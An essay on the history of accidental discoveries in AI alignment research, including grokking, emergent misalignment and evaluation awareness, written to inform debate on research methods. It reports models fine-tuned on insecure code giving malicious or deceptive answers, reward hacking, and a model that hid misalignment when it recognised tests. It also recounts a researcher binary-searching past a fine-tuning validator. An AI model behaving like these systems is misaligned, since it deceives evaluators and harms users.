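# What accidental discoveries in AI alignment say about open-ended exploration and focused research

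## What is the disagreement about?

AI alignment is the branch of artificial-intelligence research that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to keep them from causing harm as they become more capable. Alignment researchers found some of the results they now build on by accident, and people in the field disagree about what to learn from that. Some think the accidents are a reason to spend more time exploring without a fixed question, while others think they are a reason to work towards definite goals and watch for surprises.

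Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of simple computing units joined by connections of varying numerical strength. During training, a program repeatedly shows the network examples, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and adjusts the strengths slightly to reduce the error. Researchers hold back some examples to test whether the network can handle new cases. A network can get every training example right and still fail this test because it has memorised the examples, like a child who can recite a multiplication table but cannot multiply numbers that are missing from it. Engineers usually stop training at about that point, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024). Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and can give a general-purpose model a particular skill or an undesirable behaviour.

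Two of the accidental discoveries come up throughout the argument. Grokking is a network's sudden success on unseen examples long after it has memorised its training examples. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour in a model that researchers fine-tuned only on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) includes malicious advice and deception among its examples of this behaviour. Both discoveries are lucky findings, meaning valuable results that researchers were not looking for or reached by an unplanned route.

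### Two readings of a lucky finding

On one reading, lucky findings are a reason to favor open-ended exploration, in which researchers have no fixed question and follow whatever looks interesting. Nobody can plan for a really new result, because the plan would already have to contain the new idea. Researchers who take up only the questions that already look important are searching where the field's current ideas point, and the largest surprises may well lie elsewhere. Vannevar Bush, who drew up the blueprint for American science policy after the Second World War, made an earlier version of this argument in 1945. Ohid Yaqub (2017), in *Serendipity*, quotes him as saying that progress comes from "the free play of free intellects" on subjects of their own choice, and that many of the most important discoveries have come from experiments with very different purposes.

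Bush's remark about purposes doesn't quite fit his conclusion, because an experiment with a different purpose still has a purpose. The other reading starts from this point and holds that lucky findings come from aimed projects, meaning work with a stated question or target, so long as the people doing them pay attention. A stated question gives researchers expectations that can turn out to be wrong. Without one, they can get odd results but hardly an anomaly, an observation that conflicts with what they expected, so they have no good way to tell a discovery from a bug. Yaqub himself argues that an event which contrasts with no theory is mere chance. *On Serendipity in Science*, by the philosopher Samantha Copeland (2017), quotes Louis Pasteur's 1854 version of the idea, "chance favours only prepared minds". Aimed work is also useful when no accident happens, which is a large part of its appeal.

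Nearly everyone accepts that research needs both some exploration and some focus. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, is one of the firmer statements of the goal-directed side. The team works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. It wants researchers to test their work on a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal nobody can yet test directly. But the team also calls curiosity powerful for generating insights and supports exploratory projects, as long as researchers set a time limit in advance for deciding whether to continue. The team itself aims for about two weeks.

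Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic, favours more open-ended exploration. As Nanda's team describes it, he takes an interesting question or behaviour and messes around with it until he understands it. He finds objective tasks useful as a final check but is wary of relying on them earlier. A project he supervised, led by Christina Lu, began with the question "What is the Assistant?" (the character a chatbot plays) and ran for a month or two without a clear goal. Both sides end with a test, but one allows two weeks of exploration first and the other a month or two.

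The remaining dispute is about how much of each kind of research to do and what should decide the next step. Nanda's team sorts projects by the second of these. In a focused project, researchers base their decisions on the proxy task, while in an exploratory one they follow their curiosity and turn to the proxy task at the end. A researcher who sees something strange in her data can ask whether it bears on her target or whether it is the most interesting thing to pursue. Over a year, those two habits lead to very different work, even for people who agree in the abstract. Nanda's team also recommends a mixture, particularly to newer researchers, in which they pick a tentative proxy task, explore it for a few days, then reconsider it.

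### Three things called "aim"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "aim", which can mean the question an experiment is meant to answer, the purpose of the project around it, or the end goal of the field. When someone chooses a project by backchaining, reasoning backwards from an end goal (here, that advanced AI goes well), the experiment's question serves the project's purpose, which serves the end goal. Nanda's team gives an example. To be ready for advanced AI, people will need to judge how well aligned future models are. Such judgments fail if a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, so a nearer goal is to stop models from acting differently under test. The experiment is then to test whether an intervention suppresses this behaviour in a present-day model.

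The work that led to grokking was different. It had a precise aim, but nobody appears to have chosen that aim by working backwards from the goal of making AI go well. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave small networks part of the table for an arithmetic operation and tested whether they could fill in the rest, which the team likens to solving a Sudoku. They measured how often a network got the missing entries right, what share of the table it needed to see, and how many training steps it took. They wanted to understand why networks with far more adjustable numbers than they seem to need manage to do more than memorise. The main text never mentions alignment or risks from AI.

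A paper is weak evidence of what its authors first intended, because they write the introduction after they know the result. But here the account in Quanta Magazine agrees with the paper. It reports that the OpenAI team was exploring how a neural network could do mathematics, and was already checking its answers on sums that were not in its training data.

Lu's project was the reverse, a vague question pursued in a team whose work includes checking models for safety before release. Together, the two cases explain how people can disagree when both are right. Someone who says that nobody planned grokking as alignment research is right, and so is someone who answers that the team had a definite question. Grokking is evidence against choosing every project by backchaining, but not against starting with a question.

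### Four types and four mechanisms

Historians and sociologists of science have argued over accidental discovery for much longer, and Yaqub offers the most useful vocabulary. He spent six months in the archive of Robert K. Merton, the sociologist who brought the word "serendipity" into the social sciences, compiled a database of 118 cases, and added others from the literature. He sorted them by whether the discoverer had a defined problem in mind and by what the discovery solved. He required only that each story be potentially plausible and did not check the histories, so his work distinguishes types of serendipity but does not show how common each type is.

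He calls a discovery Walpolian when a targeted search solves some other problem. The name comes from Horace Walpole, who coined "serendipity" in 1754 for discoveries people "were not in quest of". In 1897 Eduard Buchner was looking for a way to extract proteins from bacteria for immunisation when he found that yeast extract with no living cells still turned sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide. The finding started the field of enzymology.

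Merton thought Walpole's definition was too narrow because researchers can also solve the problem they are targeting by an unexpected route. This is called Mertonian serendipity. For example, Charles Goodyear had spent a decade trying to make rubber withstand heat when he discovered vulcanisation by accidentally letting a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove.

The remaining two types involve no target. In the one Yaqub names after Bush, an untargeted search, or no search at all, solves a problem that already exists. In 1879 Constantin Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugar when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands, which led him to saccharin, an artificial sweetener. The other type is named after Paula Stephan, who wrote of finding answers to questions that nobody has yet posed. In 1903 Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask and saw that the broken glass held together,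 because a film of dried collodion (a cellulose solution) coated the inside. He heard only later about people injured by flying glass in car accidents, and his discovery led to safety glass.

Yaqub admits that the boundaries between these types are soft. Goodyear seems to have had no target if we consider only the moment when the rubber met the stove, but he plainly had one in the ten years before it. Fahlberg's research programme had a broad remit, but a sugar import company had set it up and paid for it. So the type assigned to a discovery depends partly on how much of its story is told. This matters for the argument over method because the case for exploration needs Bushian and Stephanian discoveries, whereas Walpolian and Mertonian ones happen to people who are pursuing something definite. Yaqub concludes that serendipity does not necessarily strengthen the rationale for untargeted research.

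He also describes four mechanisms, and one discovery can involve several of them:

- Theory-led: the result stands out because it breaks an expectation. The discoverers of uranium fission had designed their experiments to find out whether irradiating uranium produces radium, and what they found mattered more than the answer they were testing for.
- Observer-led: the habits, skills or instruments of a particular person make the difference. Many scientists had operated on an African frog whose skin contains an antimicrobial substance, and only Zasloff noticed it.
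- Error-borne: a slip produces the result. Barry Marshall kept failing to grow the stomach bacteria he was studying, because his laboratory threw its culture plates away if nothing showed after 48 hours. Over an Easter weekend the plates stayed in the incubator for five days, and the bacteria grew.
- Network-emergent: the discovery needs several people. Penzias and Wilson, who detected the background radiation of the universe, could make sense of their results only after they contacted other physicists.

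Yaqub suspects that each mechanism is necessary to some degree and that none is enough alone. He found no sign that particular mechanisms go with particular types (a chi-squared test gave p = 0.28, so chance alone could easily produce the pattern). He calls the check cursory, and it relies on the same unverified stories. If the result held up, neither side could use the forgotten plate as evidence for its view.

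### The chance event, the noticing and the follow-up

Yaqub's types describe whole discoveries. To see what a researcher might do differently, we need to divide a discovery into three stages: something unplanned happens, somebody notices it, and somebody works out what it is. In Fahlberg's case, a beaker boiled for too long and produced the compound. He noticed that his sandwich tasted sweeter than usual, then went back to the laboratory and tasted everything on his worktable until he found the source. He had made the same compound before by another method, but had missed its sweetness because he had no reason to taste it.

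*Serendipity and the History of the Philosophy of Science* (Copeland, 2023) criticizes philosophers for tending to neglect how scientists notice unexpected results. The historian Thomas Kuhn made anomalies central to his account of scientific revolutions, but he never explained in detail how scientists come to see a result as a troubling fact rather than a mistake they can dismiss. On the reading of Kuhn that Copeland endorses, he attributed this step to the individual's skill or genius. She points instead to studies of working scientists, in which colleagues argue over an odd result, suggest errors that could have produced it, and rule these out one at a time until the result needs an explanation.

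Noticing something odd is not enough to make a discovery either. In 1958 Bernard Barber and Renée Fox described two scientists who had each seen their laboratory rabbits' ears go floppy. Both found this curious and thought it worth pursuing, but only one pursued it far enough to discover what papain, the enzyme responsible, does to ear cartilage. Copeland uses the case to argue that their original observations did not differ in any way that mattered, and that the outcome depended on what happened afterward.

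She would object to dividing a discovery into moments at all. In her view, an odd event becomes the start of a discovery only in hindsight, once something valuable has come of it, and picking out one crucial accident is often arbitrary. The penicillin story alone contains several. Her warning about how people tell these stories is fair, and it means that the steps can be named with confidence only for cases that succeeded. The division is still useful because different steps depend on different things. A team can't schedule an accident, but it can run automatic checks that make one visible, and it can decide how much time its members may spend on a result nobody asked for.

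The two sides emphasize different steps in an accidental discovery. The case for exploration is strongest on the chance event, because people who enter unfamiliar territory and vary what they do should run into more strange things. The case for focused research is strongest on noticing, because a result looks strange only to someone who expected something else. The follow-up is hard to fit into a strict plan, since it usually means setting the plan aside for a while. A focused project therefore needs some free time, within or alongside it, for chasing anomalies, and much of the disagreement is about how much.

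## How were grokking and emergent misalignment found?

Power and colleagues left the accident out of the main text of their paper on grokking. The story comes from a talk by first author Alethea Power eight months later and from two magazine articles. The record for emergent misalignment is much fuller because Jan Betley, one of its discoverers, wrote down the sequence of events soon after the paper came out.

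### Grokking: the question

Power was on an OpenAI team that was trying to teach neural networks to reason and do mathematics. Two of Power's co-authors, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, wanted to know how many example sums a model needs before it can add any two numbers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024).

The sums came from modular arithmetic, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, where 11 plus 3 gives 2. The team used 97 numbers instead of 12, so the full addition table had 9,409 entries (97 × 97). They trained the network on a random share of the table and kept the rest as a test. Each number was given to the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network could learn such facts only from how the symbols combined. The network was a small transformer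 (the design behind today's language models) with about 400,000 adjustable numbers, more than enough to memorise a few thousand sums.

At first the networks got every training sum right and failed on sums they hadn't been trained on. Power said this was common when researchers try to get networks to do mathematics, and the usual response was to stop the run.

### The forgotten run

Power told the story in September 2022 at an event OpenAI hosted in San Francisco. Girl Geek X's *OpenAI Lightning Talks (Video + Transcript)* (2022) includes the full transcript. A coworker was running an experiment of this kind and forgot to stop it when he went on vacation. When he came back a week later, the network had learned the operation and could do sums it had not been trained on.

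In MIT Technology Review's account, which mentions no vacation, Burda and Edwards accidentally left some of their experiments running for days instead of hours and returned to find that they had worked. They then teamed up with colleagues to study why. Quanta Magazine's account includes the vacation, as Power's does, and adds that automatic testing showed the sudden accuracy to the rest of the team.

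| | Power's talk (Girl Geek X) | MIT Technology Review | Quanta Magazine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who left it running | One coworker, unnamed | Burda and Edwards | One team member, unnamed |
| What ran on | One experiment | Some of their experiments | One network |
| Why | He forgot it when he went on vacation | By accident | He forgot it when he went on vacation |
| How long | A week | Days instead of hours | Far past the usual stopping point |
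| How the result came to light | He came back to it | The pair came back to it | Automatic tests showed it to the team |

These accounts are mostly consistent. A week-long run can also be described as lasting days, and the forgetful coworker may well have been Burda or Edwards. None of the three versions is ideal evidence, though. Power was on the team but had not left the run on, and was giving a short, encouraging talk about persistence, which a single forgotten experiment suits very well. The magazine that names Burda and Edwards doesn't quote either of them on the episode. Quanta's account matches Power's talk except for the automatic tests, which the talk doesn't mention.

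It's unclear how the team noticed the jump, because the accounts disagree. If automatic tests revealed it, the team would have seen it no matter who was away. Otherwise, the discovery depended on the person who had started the run checking the results before deleting it, though he had good reason to think the run had failed. In all the accounts, somebody was testing the network on sums it hadn't trained on. Power compared these tests to pop quizzes that a network takes without learning from them, so researchers can repeat them throughout training without affecting the experiment. The team needed the tests anyway, because its question was about unseen sums.

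### Why the question mattered

The team's question also led it to the conditions under which grokking happens. When a network trains on a large share of the table, its accuracy rises at about the same time on the training sums and the unseen ones. The late jump appears close to the smallest share from which the network can learn the operation at all, and people who want to know how few examples are enough will run a lot of experiments there.

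For one operation, combining rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the network trained on about 25 to 30% of the table, each percentage point less of training data added 40 to 50% to the typical time before it succeeded. At that rate, a network that trains on 25% of the table needs five to eight times as long as one that trains on 30%, so a run of ordinary length would be long enough to see the success only at 30%.

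In the paper's most striking example, a network trained on half of a division table got almost all the training problems right in under 1,000 steps. It barely improved on the unseen problems until about 100,000 steps, and came close to perfect on them only after nearly a million. The team chose the settings for that run to show how late the jump can come, so the forgotten run may have been less extreme. But with those settings, a researcher who trained for ten times longer than seemed necessary would still have missed the jump.

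Earlier work on "double descent", in which a model's errors on new data fall, rise and then fall again, might have led someone to find grokking on purpose. The MIT Technology Review article mentions a 2019 paper that found this pattern in models that train for longer, and a team that followed it up might have deliberately let a few runs continue. But the grokking paper describes the effect as one that practitioners considered unusual, and says they were used to small late improvements, not a jump from guessing to perfect accuracy. Waiting days for a run that seems to have stopped improving is hard to justify when the best you expect is a small gain.

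### What the team did next

A jump like this could easily be a bug. For instance, if some of the test sums had leaked into the training data, the network would have seemed to understand them suddenly. According to Power, the team reproduced the effect many times, on many tasks, and wrote the program twice, independently. Two separate programs are unlikely to contain the same mistake.

The paper covers about a dozen operations, and the team ran most experiments three times from different random starting points. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y on the 97-hour clock, the networks failed to generalize within the time limit even when they trained on 95% of the table. If the forgotten run had used that operation, it would probably not have revealed grokking. MIT Technology Review and Quanta Magazine report that the run was on addition, though Power's talk doesn't name the operation.

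The team also compared training methods. Weight decay, which keeps pulling a network's connection strengths towards zero, had the largest effect and more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most alternatives. The researchers then plotted what was inside networks that had learned addition and found the numbers arranged in a circle, like the hours on a clock. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind now argues for focused work, later analysed a similar network to find out how it did the sums.

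The team strayed somewhat from its plan, but the paper still reports the planned measurement of how much of each table a network needs. The project would have had that result even if nobody had left a network training during a vacation.

### Emergent misalignment: the failed experiment

Betley works at Truthful AI, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of language models. In 2024 he and his colleagues, led by Owain Evans, were testing whether a fine-tuned model can describe how fine-tuning has changed it. They trained a model on examples of people who preferred a 50% chance of $100 to a guaranteed $50. The model described its approach to decisions as "bold", although the examples never contained words like "risk". Evans recounts this in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

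The group submitted this work to ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose deadline was 1 October 2024. According to Betley, the paper was already good enough to publish, but the group decided to strengthen it with more experiments. By then it was mainly interested in backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. For example, a model with a backdoor might gamble when a prompt opens with a greeting and play safe otherwise. The group wanted to see whether such a model could report that it had a backdoor.

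The group also had a backlog of failed experiments. In one, they had planned to fine-tune a model to write insecure code, which has security holes that a hacker could exploit, and then ask the model whether it wrote such code. Evans had suggested taking the examples from an older Anthropic paper. The group was fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the experiment had failed because OpenAI's validator, which screens customers' training files, rejected the file for containing too many examples that broke the company's usage policies.

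Betley tried again. He first removed examples that looked suspicious, such as those with a variable named "evil_payload", but the validator still rejected the file. He then had GPT-4o rate every remaining example from 0 to 100 for how suspicious it would look to a layman. To keep as many examples as possible, he used binary search to find the highest cut-off the validator would accept, repeatedly testing the middle of the range and keeping the upper or lower half depending on whether the file passed. The final set had 6,000 examples.

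The experiment then worked as planned. The model wrote insecure code, and when the researchers asked it to rate the security of that code out of 100, the answer was 15.

### The question nobody had planned

The experiment was about code, but while trying out the model, Betley also asked it how aligned it was with human values. Its scores were much lower than the original model's, which surprised him. Quanta Magazine gives the figure as 40 out of 100.

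Betley says he doesn't know why he asked the model to score its own alignment, since the point of the experiment was the code. Evans makes the question sound more natural. He told Daniel Filan, in an interview for an AI safety podcast, that the alignment score was "another kind of self-awareness question" and that the group was curious about it. Both men are describing events after the fact, and both may be right, since a project about self-knowledge makes it easy to ask a model one more question about itself, even an unplanned one.

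The group had reason to think this answer might be accurate, because its earlier experiments had shown that models describe their trained behaviour fairly accurately. Someone without those results could easily have dismissed the low score as noise.

Betley mentioned it to Anna Sztyber-Betley, his wife and a computer scientist at the Warsaw University of Technology. She suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, but it refused.

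The napalm test measured the wrong thing, because a model can refuse dangerous requests and still have malicious tendencies. The refusal could have ended the investigation, since it looked like evidence that the model was fine. The group later compared its model with a jailbroken one, which researchers had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The jailbroken model would explain how to build a bomb but rarely gave malicious answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code model often gave such answers, even though it still refused most requests about bombs.

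Fortunately, the researchers kept going and asked the model for three thoughts about humans and AIs. It eventually gave a clearly misaligned answer, and other harmless questions produced worse ones. When asked what to do about boredom, the model sometimes suggested taking a large dose of sleeping pills.

Evans told Filan that he was sceptical at first. Heavy fine-tuning on a narrow task can damage a model so that it answers almost at random, and some random answers will look evil. The group therefore trained comparison models. One was trained on nearly the same requests but with secure code in the answers, and it showed almost no misalignment. Another was trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class, and the misalignment mostly disappeared there too. So neither coding nor insecure code was enough by itself, and the misalignment seemed to depend on the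 model giving insecure code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

### What could have gone otherwise

Betley thinks the group was very lucky, and he has listed the points at which it could have missed the effect:

- The group could have published the first paper without further experiments.
- It could have done only a few of them. The paper came out more than three months after the conference deadline, and Betley spent the first of those months on other things because the insecure-code experiment was a low priority.
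- He could have given up when the validator rejected the file.
- The validator could have been slightly stricter. With 2,000 examples instead of 6,000 the effect is very weak, and he thinks they would probably have missed it.
- He might not have asked the model about its alignment.
- Sztyber-Betley might not have suggested checking whether the model was really misaligned.
- The "three thoughts" question, in the wording the group finally used, produces a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, and he certainly didn't ask it a hundred times.

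If 5% of answers are misaligned, someone who asks ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing none, and needs 14 tries for a slightly better than even chance of seeing one. Betley doesn't remember how he worded his original question, so his odds may have been better.

The choice of model also mattered. Betley says the group used OpenAI's service partly because it was convenient, and the effect was much stronger in GPT-4o than in the best open model they tried. According to Quanta Magazine, GPT-4o mini, a smaller version, showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked it for code. A team that chose the smaller model to save money could have run the same experiment with the same questions and found nothing.

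Several items on the list are not really luck. Betley chose to spend three more months on a finished paper, go back to a failed experiment and work around the validator because he wanted to answer the question about self-knowledge. His binary search kept the file large for that experiment, and whether the unexpected effect was visible then depended on the file's size. He could not control how strict the validator was or what the model answered on a given try. His question about alignment falls somewhere between decision and luck.

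The list also makes the discovery look less likely than it was, because it includes only the route the group actually took. Betley says that a colleague might have asked about alignment, or about humans and AIs. The same project produced another clue. Models with backdoors generally gave a higher probability of having one than comparison models did, but the insecure-code model with a backdoor gave a lower one. The group suspected that the model was lying. When Filan asked which observation had come first, Evans wasn't sure but thought it might have been the backdoor result. If so, the project's main work was already leading towards the discovery.

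The effect would have been easier to see with other training data. In June 2025 researchers at Imperial College London reported that small sets of bad medical, risky financial or extreme sports advice also cause emergent misalignment. Their models gave malicious answers 40% of the time, against 5.9% for the original insecure-code model on its broader set of questions. Evans told Filan that he didn't think the effect was "that hard to discover", and that it might show up in the original GPT-4, though nobody had tested this. Yet as far as he knows, nobody noticed it before November 2024. Somebody would probably have found it eventually, and the accidents mostly determined who did and when. Near misses go unrecorded, and Betley worries about the people who come just as close to something interesting and miss it.

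### The result and the survey

The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the group had selected because they drew out the behaviour, and 5.9% of the time on a larger set that the group had fixed in advance. The second rate is the better guide to how common the behaviour is. The original GPT-4o gave essentially no such answers in thousands of attempts. Even the fine-tuned model was inconsistent, and might invite leading Nazis to an imaginary dinner party on one try and Gandhi and Martin Luther King on the next.

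The paper came out in February 2025, and Nature later published it. Anthropic researchers have since tried a more realistic version, in which a model learns to cheat on coding tasks during training close to the company's normal process. Evans told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that this model also developed bad behaviours unrelated to coding. This makes the finding matter much more than if it had appeared only with an odd, hand-cleaned file.

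Once the finding was public, some people said it was obvious. The group had expected this, so before publishing it showed researchers a long list of possible experiments and results, with the real ones mixed in among plausible inventions, and asked how surprising each would be. Respondents found the real results highly surprising, particularly the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Because they didn't know which results were real, they couldn't adjust their expectations to match the findings, as people do when they read a finished paper.

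Evans calls it "a little survey", and it is weak evidence of what the whole field believed. But it is consistent with his other observation, that he knows of no theory that predicted this kind of generalisation. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, cites the survey as a sign of an alarming gap in the understanding of alignment.

The survey counts against backchaining, because someone who reasoned from the field's existing theories to the most important experiment would have had little reason to choose this one. As with grokking, this doesn't count against starting with a question, since the group's own question led it to build the model that behaved strangely.

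### Which type of serendipity?

Both discoveries came from research aimed at a particular problem. In Yaqub's terms, they are therefore either Mertonian, meaning the researchers solved that problem by an unexpected route, or Walpolian, meaning they solved a different one.

Grokking is Mertonian if judged by what the team wanted. Burda and Edwards were trying to get a network to add numbers it hadn't seen, and the forgotten run did it. As with Goodyear's rubber on the stove, an accident supplied what was missing, in this case more training time. But people now care about grokking mainly because it is a strange way for a network to learn, and because a network that has grokked is small enough to take apart, rather than because it gets small networks to add. By that measure the discovery solved a different problem and is Walpolian. The Walpolian label fits better for alignment research, since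 the team wasn't working on alignment.

Emergent misalignment looks Walpolian because the group wanted to know whether models can describe their own training and instead learned that a narrow bad habit can spread. One objection is that Truthful AI exists to make AI safer, so if its target was to learn how models go wrong, it reached that target by an unexpected route, which makes the discovery Mertonian. Another objection considers only the moment when Betley typed his question about human values. He remembers no purpose in asking it, so on that view the discovery came from untargeted curiosity, as the case for open-ended exploration requires.

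Betley's question to the model is the best argument for exploration in either story, though its strength depends on how much of the story you count. He asked out of idle curiosity, but he had built the model for a definite purpose, and earlier results gave him reason to believe its answer. The forgotten grokking run is a poorer example of exploration because nobody was exploring while it ran.

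## Did most other lucky findings also happen inside aimed projects?

The teams that found grokking and emergent misalignment by accident were both already working on a question, but two cases could easily be unusual. Of the eight other findings whose history is clear enough to check, six came from people with a definite question. Only one team clearly chose its question because of worries about alignment.

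Almost any experiment at a safety organisation has some connection to safety, so sorting the cases needs a rule. Here, a finding has an experimental aim if the researchers could have said beforehand what they were trying to find out or build. That aim comes from alignment only if worries about misaligned AI explain why they ran that experiment. If those worries explain the wider project but not the experiment, the aim comes "partly" from alignment.

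### Experiments on what networks can do

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a neural network gets it wrong. In 2013 Christian Szegedy of Google and several colleagues reported that changes a person would hardly notice could make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Ian Goodfellow, one of those colleagues, has said in lectures that Szegedy wanted to see how a network tells objects apart. Szegedy adjusted a picture step by step until the network put it in a different class, such as "aeroplane". He expected the picture to start looking like an aeroplane, but it looked the same.

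The team then tried the altered pictures on other networks, including some trained on different data, and many of those made mistakes too, which ruled out a quirk of one network. The team's question was about how networks work and had no link to alignment. Battista Biggio and colleagues, who worked on computer security and had a more practical aim, were also close to the finding. In the same year they published deliberate attacks of this kind on a program that detects malicious PDF files.

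The sentiment neuron came from a similar question. In 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They wanted to know whether this would teach it anything useful for other tasks, such as judging whether a review is favourable. They fitted a simple classifier to the network's 4,096 internal units, with a penalty for using many of them. The classifier relied on very few, and one unit carried most of the information about sentiment.

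OpenAI said at the time that this surprised the team. The follow-up took little extra work because the month of training was already done. When the researchers fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews. For alignment, this was an early sign that people might find a human concept inside a network and use it to control the output, but the team was studying how to learn from unlabelled text.

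The boat race is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, so they put the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there to hit them repeatedly. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

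The post doesn't identify who first saw the boat circling, but they must have looked at the agent's behaviour, because the benchmark score alone would have made it look like an excellent racer.

The behaviour was unexpected in this game, but the general problem was already known. Six months earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had listed reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, as one of five practical research problems. Dario Amodei also co-wrote the post about the boat. The accident therefore supplied a memorable example of an existing theory, whereas Evans knew of no theory that predicted emergent misalignment.

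Amodei had a safety aim of his own for Universe, the software through which the agent played. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he was excited about it as a test bed where researchers could train an agent on one racing game and watch how it behaved badly when they moved it to another. The boat displayed a different failure, and OpenAI's stated reason for including its game was to measure performance, so the finding seems to have happened only partly inside an aimed project. By the time of the interview, in July 2017, OpenAI was already de-emphasising Universe because its design worked poorly with machine learning, and the boat may be the project's best-known legacy.

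### Work by people worried about alignment

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or other strings. In early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, trainees in a programme for AI-safety researchers, were developing a way to find prompts that make a model produce a chosen output. As part of this work they grouped tokens by their position in the model's internal space, and found some strange ones near the centre, including "SolidGoldMagikarp". Out of curiosity they asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat these strings. It often failed, and instead returned a different word, evaded the request or responded with an insult.

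The pair traced several of the strings to the usernames of people who count upwards together on a Reddit forum. The likely explanation is that the names were common in the text used to draw up the list of tokens but rare in the text used to train the model, so the model had learned almost nothing about them. The pair were building an interpretability method in a programme meant to make AI safer, but they did not ask for a repeated username out of concern about alignment. The answer here is therefore also "partly". As with Betley's question to his insecure-code model, the surprise came from play inside a planned project.

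The clearest case of a project whose aim came from alignment is Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Nanda's team uses as the motivating example in its argument for goal-directed interpretability. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model, the measured rate of misalignment had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. People are less inclined to question an anomaly when it is good news. The rate fell because the model had become much better at recognising tests and picked the most ethical action when it recognised one.

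Jack Lindsey's team checked this with steering, which means changing a model's internal activity directly while it runs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans describes a common way to steer a trait such as flattery. Researchers collect pairs of responses, one with the trait and one without, and use the difference in the model's internal activity to turn the trait up or down. Lindsey's team had a way to do this for evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. When they turned it down, the misalignment rate was roughly 8%.

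The 8% figure shows that the 0% was misleading, but it may not be the true rate. The steering only partly removed the problem, so some misaligned behaviour may have stayed hidden. Evans also warns that steering can produce gibberish or behaviour the model wouldn't normally show, which could make the figure too high.

One might also object that finding faults is an auditor's job, so luck had little to do with it. The team was looking for misalignment and learned instead that its tests had stopped measuring it, which is a surprise but fairly close to what the team was looking for. If we drop the case for this reason, none of the remaining findings on the list was made in a project whose aim clearly came from alignment.

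Evans's group had another accident after emergent misalignment. He told 80,000 Hours that the researchers were trying to understand some of their earlier odd results when they fine-tuned a model on bird names. In the training examples, a user asks for a bird and the model answers with a name that was in use in the 19th century but is uncommon today. After only 200 examples, the model behaved as if it were living in the 19th century. It might name the electric telegraph as a recent invention, and it sometimes expressed the period's views about women.

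"We discovered this by accident," Evans said, adding that some models show the effect and others don't, for reasons the group is still working out. The group did have a question, which came from an earlier anomaly. It studies strange generalisation because of alignment: developers who can't predict what a model will learn from harmless-looking data can't be sure of its character. But nobody chose bird names by reasoning about AI risk, so this finding also came only partly from an aimed project.

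Emergent misalignment first came from bad behaviour in the training data. In a planned experiment, the same group asked whether they could also get it from data with nothing bad in it. They wrote 90 harmless facts that fit Adolf Hitler, such as his taste in music, and left out politics. The fine-tuned model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views. About 70 facts were also enough. Evans said that they "played around with things a bit to get this to work", but they knew what result they were trying to get. The result is about as strange as the bird names, and the researchers reached it by pursuing a stated question after the first accident had shown them where to look.

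The cost of following up these surprises is mostly unrecorded. Evans gave Filan a rough guess for a planned project, which tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. He put the total for its experiments at tens of thousands of dollars, maybe $50,000, and said GPT-4 had been expensive to fine-tune. A single run on 200 bird names would cost far less. Most of the expense of a follow-up comes from repeating the run on several models and with comparison data, which is needed to establish that an odd result is a finding.

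### Two origins that are hard to establish

In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on those numbers, and the student sometimes picks up the obsession. In a version with owls, Evans's group filtered out number sequences with any known association, and the student still preferred owls about 60% of the time. The effect was much stronger when both models came from the same original model.

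A published set-up shows how a team demonstrated an effect, but not necessarily how they first noticed it, so this experiment's tidiness doesn't show that the finding was planned. Evans explains the effect at length in the 80,000 Hours interview but doesn't say how the group came across it. They may have predicted it or found it by accident, and guessing would make the tally unreliable.

The follow-up work is also still going on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute method of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. The paper focuses on models whose internals are public, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Evans says the effect also appears in tiny networks that recognise handwriting, so LoRA may not explain every case.

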